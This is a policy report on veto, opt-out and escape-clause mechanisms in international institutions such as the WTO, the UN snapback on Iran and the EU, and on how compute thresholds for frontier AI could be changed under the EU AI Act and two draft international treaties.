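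The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all complained, in some form, that the WTO's appeal judges had created obligations that governments had never accepted. The United States objected especially to rulings that limited its use of duties on goods sold below their normal value. It also complained that appeals often took longer than the 90 days allowed. Many governments shared some of these concerns, but about 130 of the WTO's 166 members have supported a proposal to start filling the vacant seats, which the United States has kept blocking.

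While the WTO's Appellate Body has no judges, a government that loses a case can again veto the ruling by appealing. Members cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending while there are no judges to hear it. Lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". Indonesia made one in December 2022, after a panel ruled for the EU against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore.

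Opponents of the rulings could not have won a vote under reverse consensus, but they could disable the court on which that rule depended, because any member could block appointments to it. This is a cruder method than blocking a single ruling, since it leaves no member able to have an appeal heard. The United States has also lost the chance to enforce panel reports against governments that appeal "into the void", but it seems to consider this acceptable.

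As a substitute, the EU, China and a group of other members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose awards are binding without any vote. The arrangement is voluntary, and the United States has not joined. The rule that took away every losing government's veto is therefore now optional.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council votes

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the EU, to limit its nuclear programme. In return, the UN Security Council ended its sanctions on Iran in resolution 2231. Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators therefore made the return of the sanctions automatic, a mechanism called snapback.

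Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance by Iran. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions suspended. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so. Without such a resolution, the old sanctions would return at midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

Snapback reversed the effect of the permanent members' veto. Under resolution 2231, Iran's supporters needed nine votes for a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. If the notification was valid, a single permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back even if the other fourteen members objected.

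The United States tried this in August 2020. It had left the deal in 2018, but argued that resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and two successive Council presidents declined to put forward the required resolution. A month later the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government ignored the announcement. The other members did not need to outvote the United States, because they refused to accept that the countdown had started.

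France, Germany and the United Kingdom were in a stronger position because they had never left. They sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They chose this date because the mechanism was due to expire on 18 October and Russia was to take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month. During the countdown, they offered to postpone snapback by up to six months if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran agreed a new framework for inspections in September, but the three governments considered it insufficient.

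On 19 September, the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions suspended. Four members voted in favour, nine against, and two abstained. The western governments did not need their vetoes, because the resolution was five votes short. A week later, Russia and China proposed to extend the deal by six months and got the same result. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27 September.

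Iran, Russia and China then disputed the trigger, as other governments had in 2020. They argued that the three European states had skipped steps in the deal's dispute-settlement procedure and had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they were due to lift in 2023. On this view, the notification had no legal effect, and resolution 2231 and its restrictions expired in October.

The resolution's text favours the Europeans. To trigger snapback, a participant only had to believe that Iran had significantly failed to meet its commitments, and by 2025 Iran had for years enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. The resolution encourages participants to use the deal's dispute procedure but does not require them to finish it before triggering snapback. The argument that a state in breach cannot rely on a deal is stronger, but the Europeans could answer that Iran's breaches came first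 and were more serious. The resolution named no court or official to decide the question.

That omission matters because sanctions need governments to enforce them. Russia has said it does not recognise the sanctions' return, and China, Iran's largest oil customer, takes the same position. Both can also obstruct the UN committee and expert panel that are supposed to monitor compliance. Snapback denied them a veto over the return of sanctions, but they can still limit the effect on Iran.

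## How pressure at home shapes veto rights

A minister who accepts a joint decision may also have to get it through parliament, hold a coalition together and win the next election. Governments often ask for a right to refuse because they need to show voters that they have one. This report has so far mostly left out these pressures by treating each government as having a single set of preferences.

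### Bargaining at home and abroad

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a negotiator bargains with other governments at one level and needs approval at home at the other. Approval can be formal, such as a vote in parliament, or informal. For example, if trade unions refuse to cooperate with spending cuts that their government has promised the IMF, they have in effect rejected the agreement. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win approval at home the government's win-set. Two governments can make a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

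Suppose two states are negotiating a compute threshold. State A wants a low one, and its parliament will accept anything up to 10²⁶ FLOP. State B has large AI companies and wants a high one, and its parliament will accept anything down to 10²⁵. If they settle on the midpoint in powers of ten, the threshold is about 3 × 10²⁵. If B's constitution instead requires a two-thirds majority, and the extra legislators whose votes are needed will accept nothing below 3 × 10²⁵, the midpoint rises to about 6 × 10²⁵. B gets a better deal because its negotiator has less room to concede. But if those legislators insist on at least 3 × 10²⁶, no threshold can pass both parliaments.

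American negotiators used this kind of constraint in the Panama Canal talks. The Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. The tactic is risky, however, when both sides are constrained. Before the Falklands War, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each for domestic reasons.

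A negotiator can also exaggerate the opposition at home, so other governments may ask for proof that a deal can pass before they make concessions. They have good reason to ask, because a government may promise something it cannot get approved at home. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, as distinct from a government breaking its word because it gains by doing so. The other side loses the agreement in both cases and may not be able to tell which has happened.

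Pressure from abroad can also help a leader overcome opponents at home. At the Bonn summit in 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to lift its controls on oil prices. Putnam found that a faction in each government had already wanted the policy but had been too weak to get it adopted. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt acted reluctant in public and let the others push him into a stimulus he privately favoured. An easy right to opt out would have made it harder for him to keep up this act, because his opponents at home could have told him to opt out.

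### Why leaving for a while should cost something

A government that can get an agreement approved today may not know how strong the opposition will be in five years. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a state suspend its obligations without breaking or leaving the agreement. In the paper's model, two governments first agree on the penalty for using the clause. They then set their trade barriers each year, while unpredictable events change how hard domestic firms push for protection.

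In an invented example, breaking a rule for one year is worth 2 to a government in an ordinary year and 20 when an important industry is collapsing. If the rule allows no exceptions, breaking it ends the agreement, and the government loses future cooperation worth 15. The government therefore complies in ordinary years and abandons the agreement in the crisis.

An escape clause with a price of 8 prevents this. In an ordinary year the government still complies, because using the clause would gain it only 2 before paying the price. In the crisis it pays and keeps the agreement, which leaves it 12 ahead, compared with 5 if it abandoned the agreement. At a price of 1 it would use the clause every year, and the rule would mean little. At a price of 16 it would do better in the crisis to let the agreement collapse.

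Rosendorff and Milner conclude that an escape clause makes cooperation deeper and more durable if the penalty for using it is set at the right level. Governments will promise more if they know they can suspend a commitment in a bad year, and they tolerate one another's use of the clause because they may need it themselves. The clause also makes the first agreement easier to reach, because a government that gets a poor deal does not have to bear all its consequences forever.

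In world trade, a government that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it hurt or accept equivalent barriers against its own goods. Duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices require no compensation, and some economists call them a poor man's escape clause. This gives governments an incentive to claim that strong but fair competition is unfair.

The model fits trade better than some other subjects. A country can lift a tariff the next year, but a temporary exit from a ban on releasing dangerous AI model weights could do permanent harm. The model also assumes that the pressure at home will pass. When the United States rejected the health amendments after a change of government, its exit carried no penalty and had no end date, and nothing in the procedure encouraged it to return.

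### The empty chair and the Luxembourg compromise

The European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, had no escape clause for a government about to lose its veto. Its treaty provided for qualified majority voting on many subjects from January 1966. France had 4 of the 17 votes and a decision needed 12, so the other five members could outvote it if they all agreed. President Charles de Gaulle opposed the change, and France feared that a majority might undo the common farm policy it had worked hard to get. De Gaulle also opposed a plan to give the Commission and the Parliament more power over the budget.

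When talks on funding the farm policy failed, France withdrew its permanent representative on 1 July 1965 and boycotted the Council for six months. Pressure at home helped to end this "empty chair" crisis. In *Spanning the River*, Van Middelaar (2008) says the German election in September and the French one in December contributed decisively. French farmers depended on the policy that the boycott was holding up, and de Gaulle failed to win the presidency in the first round.

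In January 1966 the six governments met in Luxembourg and agreed that, where a state's "very important interests" were at stake, they would try to find a solution within a reasonable time that all of them could accept. France added that discussion must continue until they were unanimous. The other five did not accept this, but all six noted the disagreement and resumed their work together. They did not define a very important interest or choose anyone to judge whether a state had one.

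This made the right easy to use, and governments used it often. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, they came to invoke it over minor matters, and unanimity became the normal way to decide. Rosendorff and Milner's model predicts roughly this result when governments can use an escape clause without penalty.

The compromise still protected a government only if the others were willing to respect it. In May 1982, Britain held up the annual decision on farm prices to get a better deal on its payments to the budget. The Council voted anyway, and Britain lost. The British farm minister, Peter Walker, told Parliament that seven member states had destroyed the compromise, according to Hansard (1982), the record of British parliamentary debates. France and Ireland normally supported governments that invoked the compromise, but they refused this time because Britain's complaint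 was really about its budget payments.

West Germany had always opposed the veto in principle and had joined the vote against Britain. Three years later it used the compromise to resist a 1.8% cut in cereal prices. The chair again called a vote, but Germany, Britain, Denmark, France, Greece and Ireland refused to take part, and the cut failed (Hansard (1985)). The text of the compromise had not changed. Germany succeeded because enough governments withheld their votes, even though some of them may have wanted the cut. Britain's minister regretted that it had failed.

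The Single European Act, a treaty in force from July 1987, extended majority voting, and governments began to use it. Greece invoked the Luxembourg compromise in June 1988, but formal uses became rare. In 1999 the British government said it knew of no formal use since it had taken office two years earlier (Hansard, 1999). Governments may have kept threatening to invoke the compromise, though, since Britain did so that same year against the law on artists' resale rights.

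*Not dead yet. Revisiting the 'Luxembourg Veto' and its Foundations* (2017) argues that the veto survives as an informal promise among a few governments to form a blocking minority for one another. The promise has limits. When David Cameron, the British prime minister, explored in 2014 whether he could use it to stop Jean-Claude Juncker from becoming Commission president, the French president, François Hollande, answered that an appointment did not determine a country's future.

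*Not dead yet* also gives a practical reason for keeping the veto: the EU depends on national governments to carry out its decisions. In September 2015 the Council outvoted the Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia on a compulsory scheme for sharing out asylum seekers who had arrived in Italy and Greece. The Slovak prime minister said he would not apply the quotas, and Hungary held a referendum against them. Governments had planned to move 160,000 people but moved only about 35,000. The Court of Justice later ruled that the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had broken the law, but by then the scheme had expired.

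The case supports the argument less clearly than it first seems, because governments that had voted for the scheme also took in far fewer people than they had promised, and the reception centres in Italy and Greece worked badly. Requiring unanimity would have spared the EU a public defeat but probably would not have produced a scheme that worked.

### Emergency brakes

The Lisbon Treaty, in force since 2009, put a narrower version of this protection into law. It extended majority voting to social security for people who work in another member state, to some rules of criminal procedure and to the definition of serious cross-border crimes. In exchange, any government can stop a draft that it believes would damage important aspects of its social security system or fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system. The draft then goes to the European Council, where national leaders normally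 decide by consensus. According to EUR-Lex's *Flexibility in EU decision-making*, the most resistant governments agreed to give up unanimity on these subjects because of this safeguard.

The brake works differently in social security and criminal law. In social security, the draft fails if the leaders do nothing for four months, so one government can in effect veto it. In criminal law, nine or more states can adopt the draft among themselves if the leaders do not agree. A government that pulls the criminal law brake can therefore protect its own courts, but might not stop other states from adopting the draft.

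Öberg (2021), in *Exit, voice and consensus*, reviewed the criminal laws the EU had adopted under these provisions and found that no government had ever used the brake. Belgium came close when it argued that a draft giving suspects access to a lawyer would upset the way its magistrates investigate crimes, the kind of objection the brake was designed for. The final law was weaker than the Commission's proposal but kept the principle Belgium disliked, and Belgium abstained. Poland made a similar complaint about a law on legal aid and also abstained.

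Öberg infers that pulling the brake is politically harder for a government than voting no under unanimity, because it has to stand alone and claim that its legal system is in danger. It would rather join a blocking minority. This difficulty may be enough to prevent casual use, but perhaps too great for cases like Belgium's. The brake could also have influenced drafts before any government needed to threaten to use it. For example, the Council's rule on trials held in the defendant's absence was less ambitious than the Commission's proposal, though Öberg doubts that the brake was the reason.

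National courts can make governments more likely to resist. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court said that the German government must oppose EU measures that exceed the EU's powers, if necessary by appealing to the Luxembourg compromise. In Putnam's terms, the court narrowed the government's win-set, and it also gave German ministers a believable reason to tell the Council that they could not concede.

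### Yellow cards

Since 2009, national parliaments have had eight weeks to object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to the member states. Each country's parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. Objections worth a third of the votes, now 18 of 54, trigger a "yellow card". For drafts on police cooperation and criminal justice, a quarter is enough. The Commission must then review its proposal and give reasons for its decision, but it may keep the text unchanged.

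Parliaments have reached the threshold three times, according to the European Commission's *Subsidiarity control mechanism*.

| Year | Proposal | Voting rule in the Council | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Rules on the right to strike when it conflicts with companies' freedom to operate across borders | Unanimity | The Commission withdrew it |
| 2013 | A European prosecutor for fraud against the EU budget | Unanimity | The Commission kept it, and 20 states went ahead without the rest |
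| 2016 | Pay for workers sent temporarily to another member state | Qualified majority | The Commission kept it, and it became law in 2018 |

The results match the voting rule in each case. The first two proposals needed every government's support, so a parliament's objection was a warning that its government might use a veto. The Commission withdrew its strike proposal because it did not expect enough political support, though it denied that the text had broken the rule the parliaments cited. In 2016 the objections came from 11 countries, ten of them in central and eastern Europe, whose workers and firms benefited from the existing rules. Under qualified majority voting, the other governments could outvote them. Three cases are too few to prove the pattern, but they suggest that a yellow card alerts the Commission to opposition and adds little power of its own.

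A stronger version, the "orange card", requires objections worth a majority of the votes. If the Commission keeps its proposal, 55% of the Council's members or a majority in the European Parliament can end the procedure. No proposal has received an orange card.

Dissatisfied with the yellow card system, national parliaments called for changes to it at the end of 2024 through a conference of their EU committees. The Commission replied that the threshold should not be lowered and that doing so would need a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. A European Parliament (2025) resolution also called for stronger cards. Another idea is a "green card" with a lower threshold, which would give national parliaments a more constructive role in EU lawmaking.

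### Norway and the post

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) but have no vote on EU laws. Their experts can advise the Commission while it drafts them, which amounts to a consultation right. A relevant EU law applies to the three states only after a joint committee adds it to the EEA Agreement. The committee decides by agreement between the EU and the three states, which must take a single position, so if Norway refuses a law, the law is not added for Iceland or Liechtenstein either.

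If a state refuses a new law, Article 102 gives the two sides six months to find a solution. If they fail, the part of the agreement that the law affects is provisionally suspended after another six months, unless the committee decides otherwise. People and companies keep the rights they have already acquired. A state that refuses one law may therefore lose market access under older laws that it likes, and it cannot know in advance exactly how much of the agreement the EU will treat as affected.

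Norway tested the article over the third postal directive, a 2008 law that ended national monopolies on delivering light letters. Trade unions and rural voters feared worse service and higher prices in remote areas. In April 2011 the governing Labour Party's congress voted against the directive, although the party's leaders had been willing to accept it. In May the government told the EU that Norway would not adopt it, the first such refusal since the EEA began in 1994.

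The EU protested but did not suspend any part of the agreement. After the 2013 election a new conservative-led government withdrew the refusal, and Norway opened its letter market in January 2016. The refusal resembled one of Rosendorff and Milner's temporary exits, except that an election ended it and Norway faced no penalty. The EU may have been patient because the letter market was a minor issue, so the case does not show how it would respond to a refusal on energy or banking.

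Refusing EU law is still a demand in Norwegian politics. Because the government has the right to refuse, it cannot tell a coalition partner that it has no choice. In January 2025 the Centre Party left the coalition government because Labour wanted to adopt three EU energy directives.

### The Stormont Brake

Northern Ireland left the EU with the rest of the United Kingdom but still applies many EU rules on goods, to avoid checks at the border with Ireland. The EU can change those rules without asking anyone in Northern Ireland. Unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, objected to this and to the checks on goods from Britain. The largest unionist party, the DUP, brought down the regional government in 2022.

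In February 2023 the UK and the EU agreed on the Stormont Brake. If the EU amends or replaces a rule that the brake covers, 30 of the Northern Ireland Assembly's 90 members, from at least two parties, can ask the British government to stop the change. They must show that the new rule differs significantly from the old one and would have a significant, lasting effect on everyday life that is specific to Northern Ireland. The brake is meant as a last resort, and members must consult businesses and others before using it.

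If the British government agrees that the conditions are met, it notifies the EU, and the change does not apply in Northern Ireland for the time being. A joint UK-EU committee then discusses the change. The UK can continue to refuse it there, which makes the brake a veto, but the EU can take measures in response. The EU can also ask arbitrators to decide whether the UK met the conditions. If they find that it did not, the change must apply.

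Unionist members first tried to trigger the brake in December 2024, against new EU rules on labelling and packaging chemicals. They argued that suppliers in Britain might stop selling to Northern Ireland if they had to print different labels for such a small market. In January 2025 Hilary Benn, the minister responsible for Northern Ireland, refused. He said the change would not have the required effect on everyday life, but promised to consult on using the same labelling rules throughout the UK. Unionist politicians answered that the brake was worthless if it could not stop a change like this.

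Benn may have read the conditions correctly, since they were written to make the brake hard to use. But a refusal was also likely because of who would bear the consequences of using it. The Assembly members would have pleased their voters by stopping the rule, while the British government would have faced the EU's response and damaged a relationship it was trying to improve. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the government that wants relief also bears the consequences, whereas under the brake two different groups of politicians decide whether the relief is worth them.

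### Switzerland's proposed bargain

Switzerland has a similar problem, but its potential objectors are much more powerful because voters can challenge treaties and laws in referendums. It takes part in much of the single market through separate agreements, most of which do not update automatically when EU law changes. Refusing an update carries no formal penalty, but the EU has imposed informal ones. After Swiss voters narrowly backed limits on immigration in 2014, the EU restricted Swiss participation in its research programme. In 2021 Switzerland abandoned talks on a framework for the agreements, and the EU stopped updating the agreement that gave Swiss medical devices easy access to its market.

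In December 2024 Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a new package. Under it, Switzerland would normally adopt new EU laws in the fields the market agreements cover, including air and land transport, free movement, product standards, electricity and food safety. Swiss experts would help prepare those laws but would not vote on them. The Swiss parliament and voters could still refuse an update. The EU could then take compensatory measures, in that agreement or another market agreement, and an arbitration tribunal could decide whether those measures were proportionate.

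The package also contains an escape clause for immigration. If free movement caused serious economic or social problems, Switzerland could ask a joint committee for permission to limit it, and take the matter to the tribunal if the committee did not agree. The EU could respond to protective measures by rebalancing the agreement.

As of October 2026 the package was not in force, and Swiss voters had not yet decided on it. The Swiss People's Party opposes it, arguing that a right to refuse means little if the EU can punish Switzerland for using it. Supporters reply that the EU already punishes refusals and that the package would limit those punishments. Supporters have the better argument on this point, because proportionate measures subject to a tribunal are easier to predict than exclusion from an unrelated research programme. But these measures also make Switzerland's obligation to follow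 EU law more explicit, and voters may object to that more than to the expected penalties for refusing.

### Do these rights calm opposition?

Veto rights seem to reassure governments most when they are signing an agreement. France returned to its seat in the Council after the Luxembourg Compromise, and reluctant governments accepted majority voting on criminal law once they had an emergency brake. The other governments did not have to concede much on the substance of any particular law in either case.

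The Stormont Brake did not win over the DUP, which rejected the 2023 agreement and stayed out of the regional government for almost another year, until the British government offered further changes to trade within the UK. The brake applied only to future rules, so it did not address unionists' main complaint, which was about existing checks.

Later demands to use a veto right are weaker evidence than they seem that the right creates opposition, because states usually create these rights where opposition is already strong. Norway would still have had a Centre Party without Article 102. But the right gives opponents something specific to ask for each time a new law arrives. This may be healthy if it shifts the argument from membership to a narrower issue such as postal deliveries. It becomes a grievance when the government has presented the right as a veto and then argues that it can't be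 used.

The risk of such a grievance depends partly on whether those who object can use the right themselves. A Swiss majority that rejected an update under the package would get its way and bear the consequences. National parliaments and Northern Ireland's Assembly members can only ask someone else to act, and each refusal gives them a reason to demand a right they can use without permission.

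## Who could change a compute threshold for frontier AI

The EU's AI Act sets a compute threshold, but no international body sets one yet. Two draft treaties published in 2025 would create others. All three texts include rules for changing the figure, which governments would need to use often because a compute threshold goes out of date faster than most technical limits.

### Why a fixed threshold weakens

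Developers keep finding better ways to train AI models, so the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, training becomes roughly three times as efficient each year, with a likely range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

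Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the threefold figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but warn that progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh, a reduction that would ordinarily take around two years.

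Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency triples in the year after signing, a run at the cap will then produce a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when governments signed the treaty. This number is the run's effective scale. The table shows how it grows at three rates of efficiency improvement. The sixfold rate is slightly above Ho's range, but progress may have sped up since 2024.

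| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective scale during a six-month delay | Time until a cap of 10²⁴ allows what 10²⁵ once did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 years |

The computation developers use for their largest models has also doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). If a threshold is meant to pick out only the few most advanced models, this growth is a reason to raise it, because more and more ordinary models will cross it. Ansari mentions advice from Erben and colleagues that the EU should raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

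If the threshold is meant to mark a level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it instead. Two governments can therefore agree on how fast AI is improving and still want to move the threshold in opposite directions.

There is no agreement on the starting figure either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed recent treaty proposals and found thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal calls for the parties to review the figure at least once a year, while other researchers want it revised as often as every couple of months. If training efficiency triples each year, the effective scale of training allowed under a fixed threshold triples between annual reviews but grows by only a fifth in two months.

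### The EU's objection right

The EU allows models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the threshold, and can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to change the threshold. The Commission "shall" amend it by delegated act when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved. It can raise or lower the threshold, and says it could also add others.

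The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection needs the usual majority for delegated acts in the institution that raises it, which in the Parliament is 361 of its 720 members.

This right does not help a government that wants a lower threshold if the Commission does not change it. The Act obliges the Commission to act "when necessary", but the Commission decides when that is. The Parliament or the Council could revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, but the threshold would then stay the same until the EU passed a new law.

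The EU passed a new law on AI in 2026, known as the omnibus. It appeared on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect three days later, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not amend Article 51. It rewrites parts of Article 97, which contains the rules on objections, but those rules still cover the threshold. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, also lists no changes to the threshold.

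The Parliament and the Council thus left the figure at 10²⁵ while the Act was open for amendment. The Commission does not appear to have used its own power to change it either. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and is automatically extended for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the first period ends.

The Commission can partly make up for an outdated threshold by designating individual models as systemic risks. A model below 10²⁵ FLOP can qualify because of its measured capabilities, its number of users or the tools it can operate. This lets the Commission deal with one unexpectedly capable model without changing the threshold for the others.

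### Two draft treaties with the same emergency power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. A draft treaty published with the book would stop developers from building it. Scher and colleagues at the same organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a second draft in November 2025. The drafts share much of their wording but give the final decision on thresholds to different states.

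Both would create a technical staff under a Director-General, who could change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an Executive Council approved it.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes in Article III that the Council have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the other parties would elect the remaining ten for two-year terms. The Council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of the members present and voting. No member would have a veto, so the other thirteen members could adopt a threshold that both the United States and China opposed.

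Ten of the Council's 15 members would need to attend for a meeting to be valid. If exactly ten came and all voted, six could approve a change. This rule also makes it easier to block a proposal by boycott than by vote. When all 15 members vote, opponents need eight votes to defeat a proposal, but six members could prevent a decision by staying away. A careful negotiator would probably want to close this gap, for instance by counting absent members as abstaining.

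Scher and colleagues' Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Every positive decision would need both countries' approval, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. They could invite other governments to join a discussion, but those governments would have no vote on a limit that also bound them. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without both countries, and that an agreement would be easier to adapt if few states had to approve each change. The second argument depends on the Council staying small, but they expect that other powerful states may eventually join, each with its own veto.

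It is also unclear whether a Council member could veto the Director-General's emergency changes before their 30 days are up. The provision on emergency changes implies that they last the full period, but Council members have a general power to veto decisions of the technical staff. The commentary on the draft suggests that this power covers even rapid decisions. If so, the United States or China could cancel an emergency cut to the threshold on its first day.

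### Lowering a limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³

Suppose that on day 0, officials conclude that new training methods have made a run of 10²³ FLOP as dangerous as one of 10²⁴ used to be, and want to lower the limit accordingly. Scher and colleagues' draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the example assumes the draft published with the book starts from the same figure.

The example is hypothetical for the EU, whose real threshold is ten times higher and triggers duties instead of a ban. A systemic-risk threshold of 10²³ would also make little sense there because, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, the EU already uses that figure to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The example applies the EU's procedure to the same numbers only to make the comparison easier.

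Under the EU procedure, the Commission must first prepare the delegated act and consult national experts. If this takes three months, the objection period runs from about day 90 to about day 180. The old limit of 10²⁴ applies throughout. An extension postpones the change to about day 270. By then, the effective scale of a run at the old limit is 2.3 times as large if efficiency triples each year, or 3.8 times as large if it grows sixfold each year. The Parliament and the Council can shorten the wait if both announce early that they will not object.

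Under either treaty draft, the Director-General can lower the limit immediately, but whether the cut lasts beyond day 30 depends on the Council. In the book's version, a majority can make the cut last, even if the United States and China vote against it. In Scher and colleagues' version, the limit goes back to 10²⁴ if either country rejects the cut or fails to decide.

| | EU procedure (hypothetical figures) | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
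|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the change | The Commission | The Director-General | The Director-General |
| Limit on day 1 | 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 10²³, unless a Council member can veto it at once |
| Limit on day 31 if nobody else acts | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Limit on day 200 if nobody else acts | 10²³, or 10²⁴ if the period was extended | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| Fewest that can stop a lasting cut | 361 members of the Parliament, or 20 governments with 65% of the population | 8 of 15 Council members voting no, or 6 staying away | The United States or China alone |

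The treaty drafts allow a faster change than the EU procedure, but the old limit returns if the Council does not act, whereas in the EU inaction lets the new limit take effect. A Director-General who expected the Council to be deadlocked might issue the same order again on day 31. Neither draft's Article III rules this out, and a series of monthly orders could keep the limit at 10²³ without the Council's approval. The book's Council could recall the Director-General by a two-thirds majority. In Scher and colleagues' version, a recall would need both countries' agreement, so a country that favored the orders could block it.

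The 30 days would delay most projects without ending them. A developer halfway through a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would apparently have to stop, because Scher and colleagues require governments to halt any run above the limit. The developer could wait for the cut to lapse and then seek permission to resume. But cutting the limit without warning is important for a ban on training, because developers who knew months ahead could finish large runs under the old limit and keep the resulting models.

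Cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10²³ FLOP, would also require tighter control of computer chips. Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips outside monitored facilities. By their estimate, 16 of these chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes secret training above the limit impractical. The same chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. To keep the two-year margin, governments would have to monitor anyone with more than one H100.

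The Director-General could reduce the permitted cluster size under the same emergency power, but finding the chips would take much longer than issuing the order. Scher and colleagues expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be quite difficult to locate. A limit of 10²³ could therefore take effect long before anyone could reliably enforce it.

### Should tightening be easier than loosening?

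None of the three procedures explicitly sets different voting rules for lowering and raising a threshold, and this favours loosening. Better algorithms increase the effective scale of training allowed under a fixed threshold even if no one changes the rules, but the Commission or a Council must act to offset that increase. Under Scher and colleagues' rule, a country that wants weaker limits can usually get them by refusing to agree to a lower threshold.

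Setting the threshold too high is also harder to undo than setting it too low, because the Council can reverse an excessive cut but cannot recall a dangerous model's weights once they are published. This supports letting a cut take effect with fewer votes than an increase, at least where training above the threshold is banned.

Governments have good reasons to resist such a rule. Officials whose job is to prevent disasters may care too little about the downsides of a ban. States whose companies are behind may also vote to lower the threshold because doing so would stop the leaders while everyone else catches up. The United States would have particular reason to worry about this in a 15-member Council, where most members would have no frontier developers.

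A government may also fear that it could never reverse a cut. Once the United States and China had approved a limit of 10²³, either could block a return to 10²⁴. A country that would accept the lower limit for a year might therefore refuse it altogether. The Council could instead approve cuts for a fixed period, but the lower limit would then lapse if relations between the two countries were too poor to renew it.

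Exceptions can make a strict limit easier to accept. Scher and colleagues would let the technical staff permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, unless a Council member vetoed the exception. A government could then get an exception for a useful project without raising the limit for everyone.

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may already make large increases in the compute threshold harder than cuts. Under Article XIV, a Council majority can change definitions and methods, but changing the purpose of an article requires a formal amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and any party can block it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A state could argue that raising the threshold to 10²⁷ FLOP would defeat the treaty's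 purpose and therefore require an amendment, while lowering it to 10²³ would not. The draft does not specify how large an increase would count as a change of purpose.

The limit could also fall automatically. If it dropped by two thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The United States or China would then need the other's agreement to stop the tightening, rather than to start it. Ansari points out that the EU has no such formula.

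But a fixed schedule could easily be wrong. If efficiency really grew by only 1.8 times a year, the limit after two years would be 2.8 times lower than necessary. Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into better training methods, and automatic cuts would become excessive if the ban worked. A schedule would therefore need regular corrections based on evidence. Their draft would provide some of that evidence, because inspectors would monitor all runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and could see how much capability developers got from them.

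If models above the threshold are banned, a sensible compromise would let a majority lower the threshold for a year but require a larger majority to raise it. The case for treating the two changes differently is much weaker in the EU, where crossing the threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that falls below it.

### Objections to counting FLOP

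All these procedures depend on FLOP being worth regulating. Critics object that FLOP measures effort instead of danger. Digital Magazin argues that an efficient model below the threshold can have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Scholefield and colleagues also note that the relationship between computation and capability is only an observed pattern, so it could change without warning.

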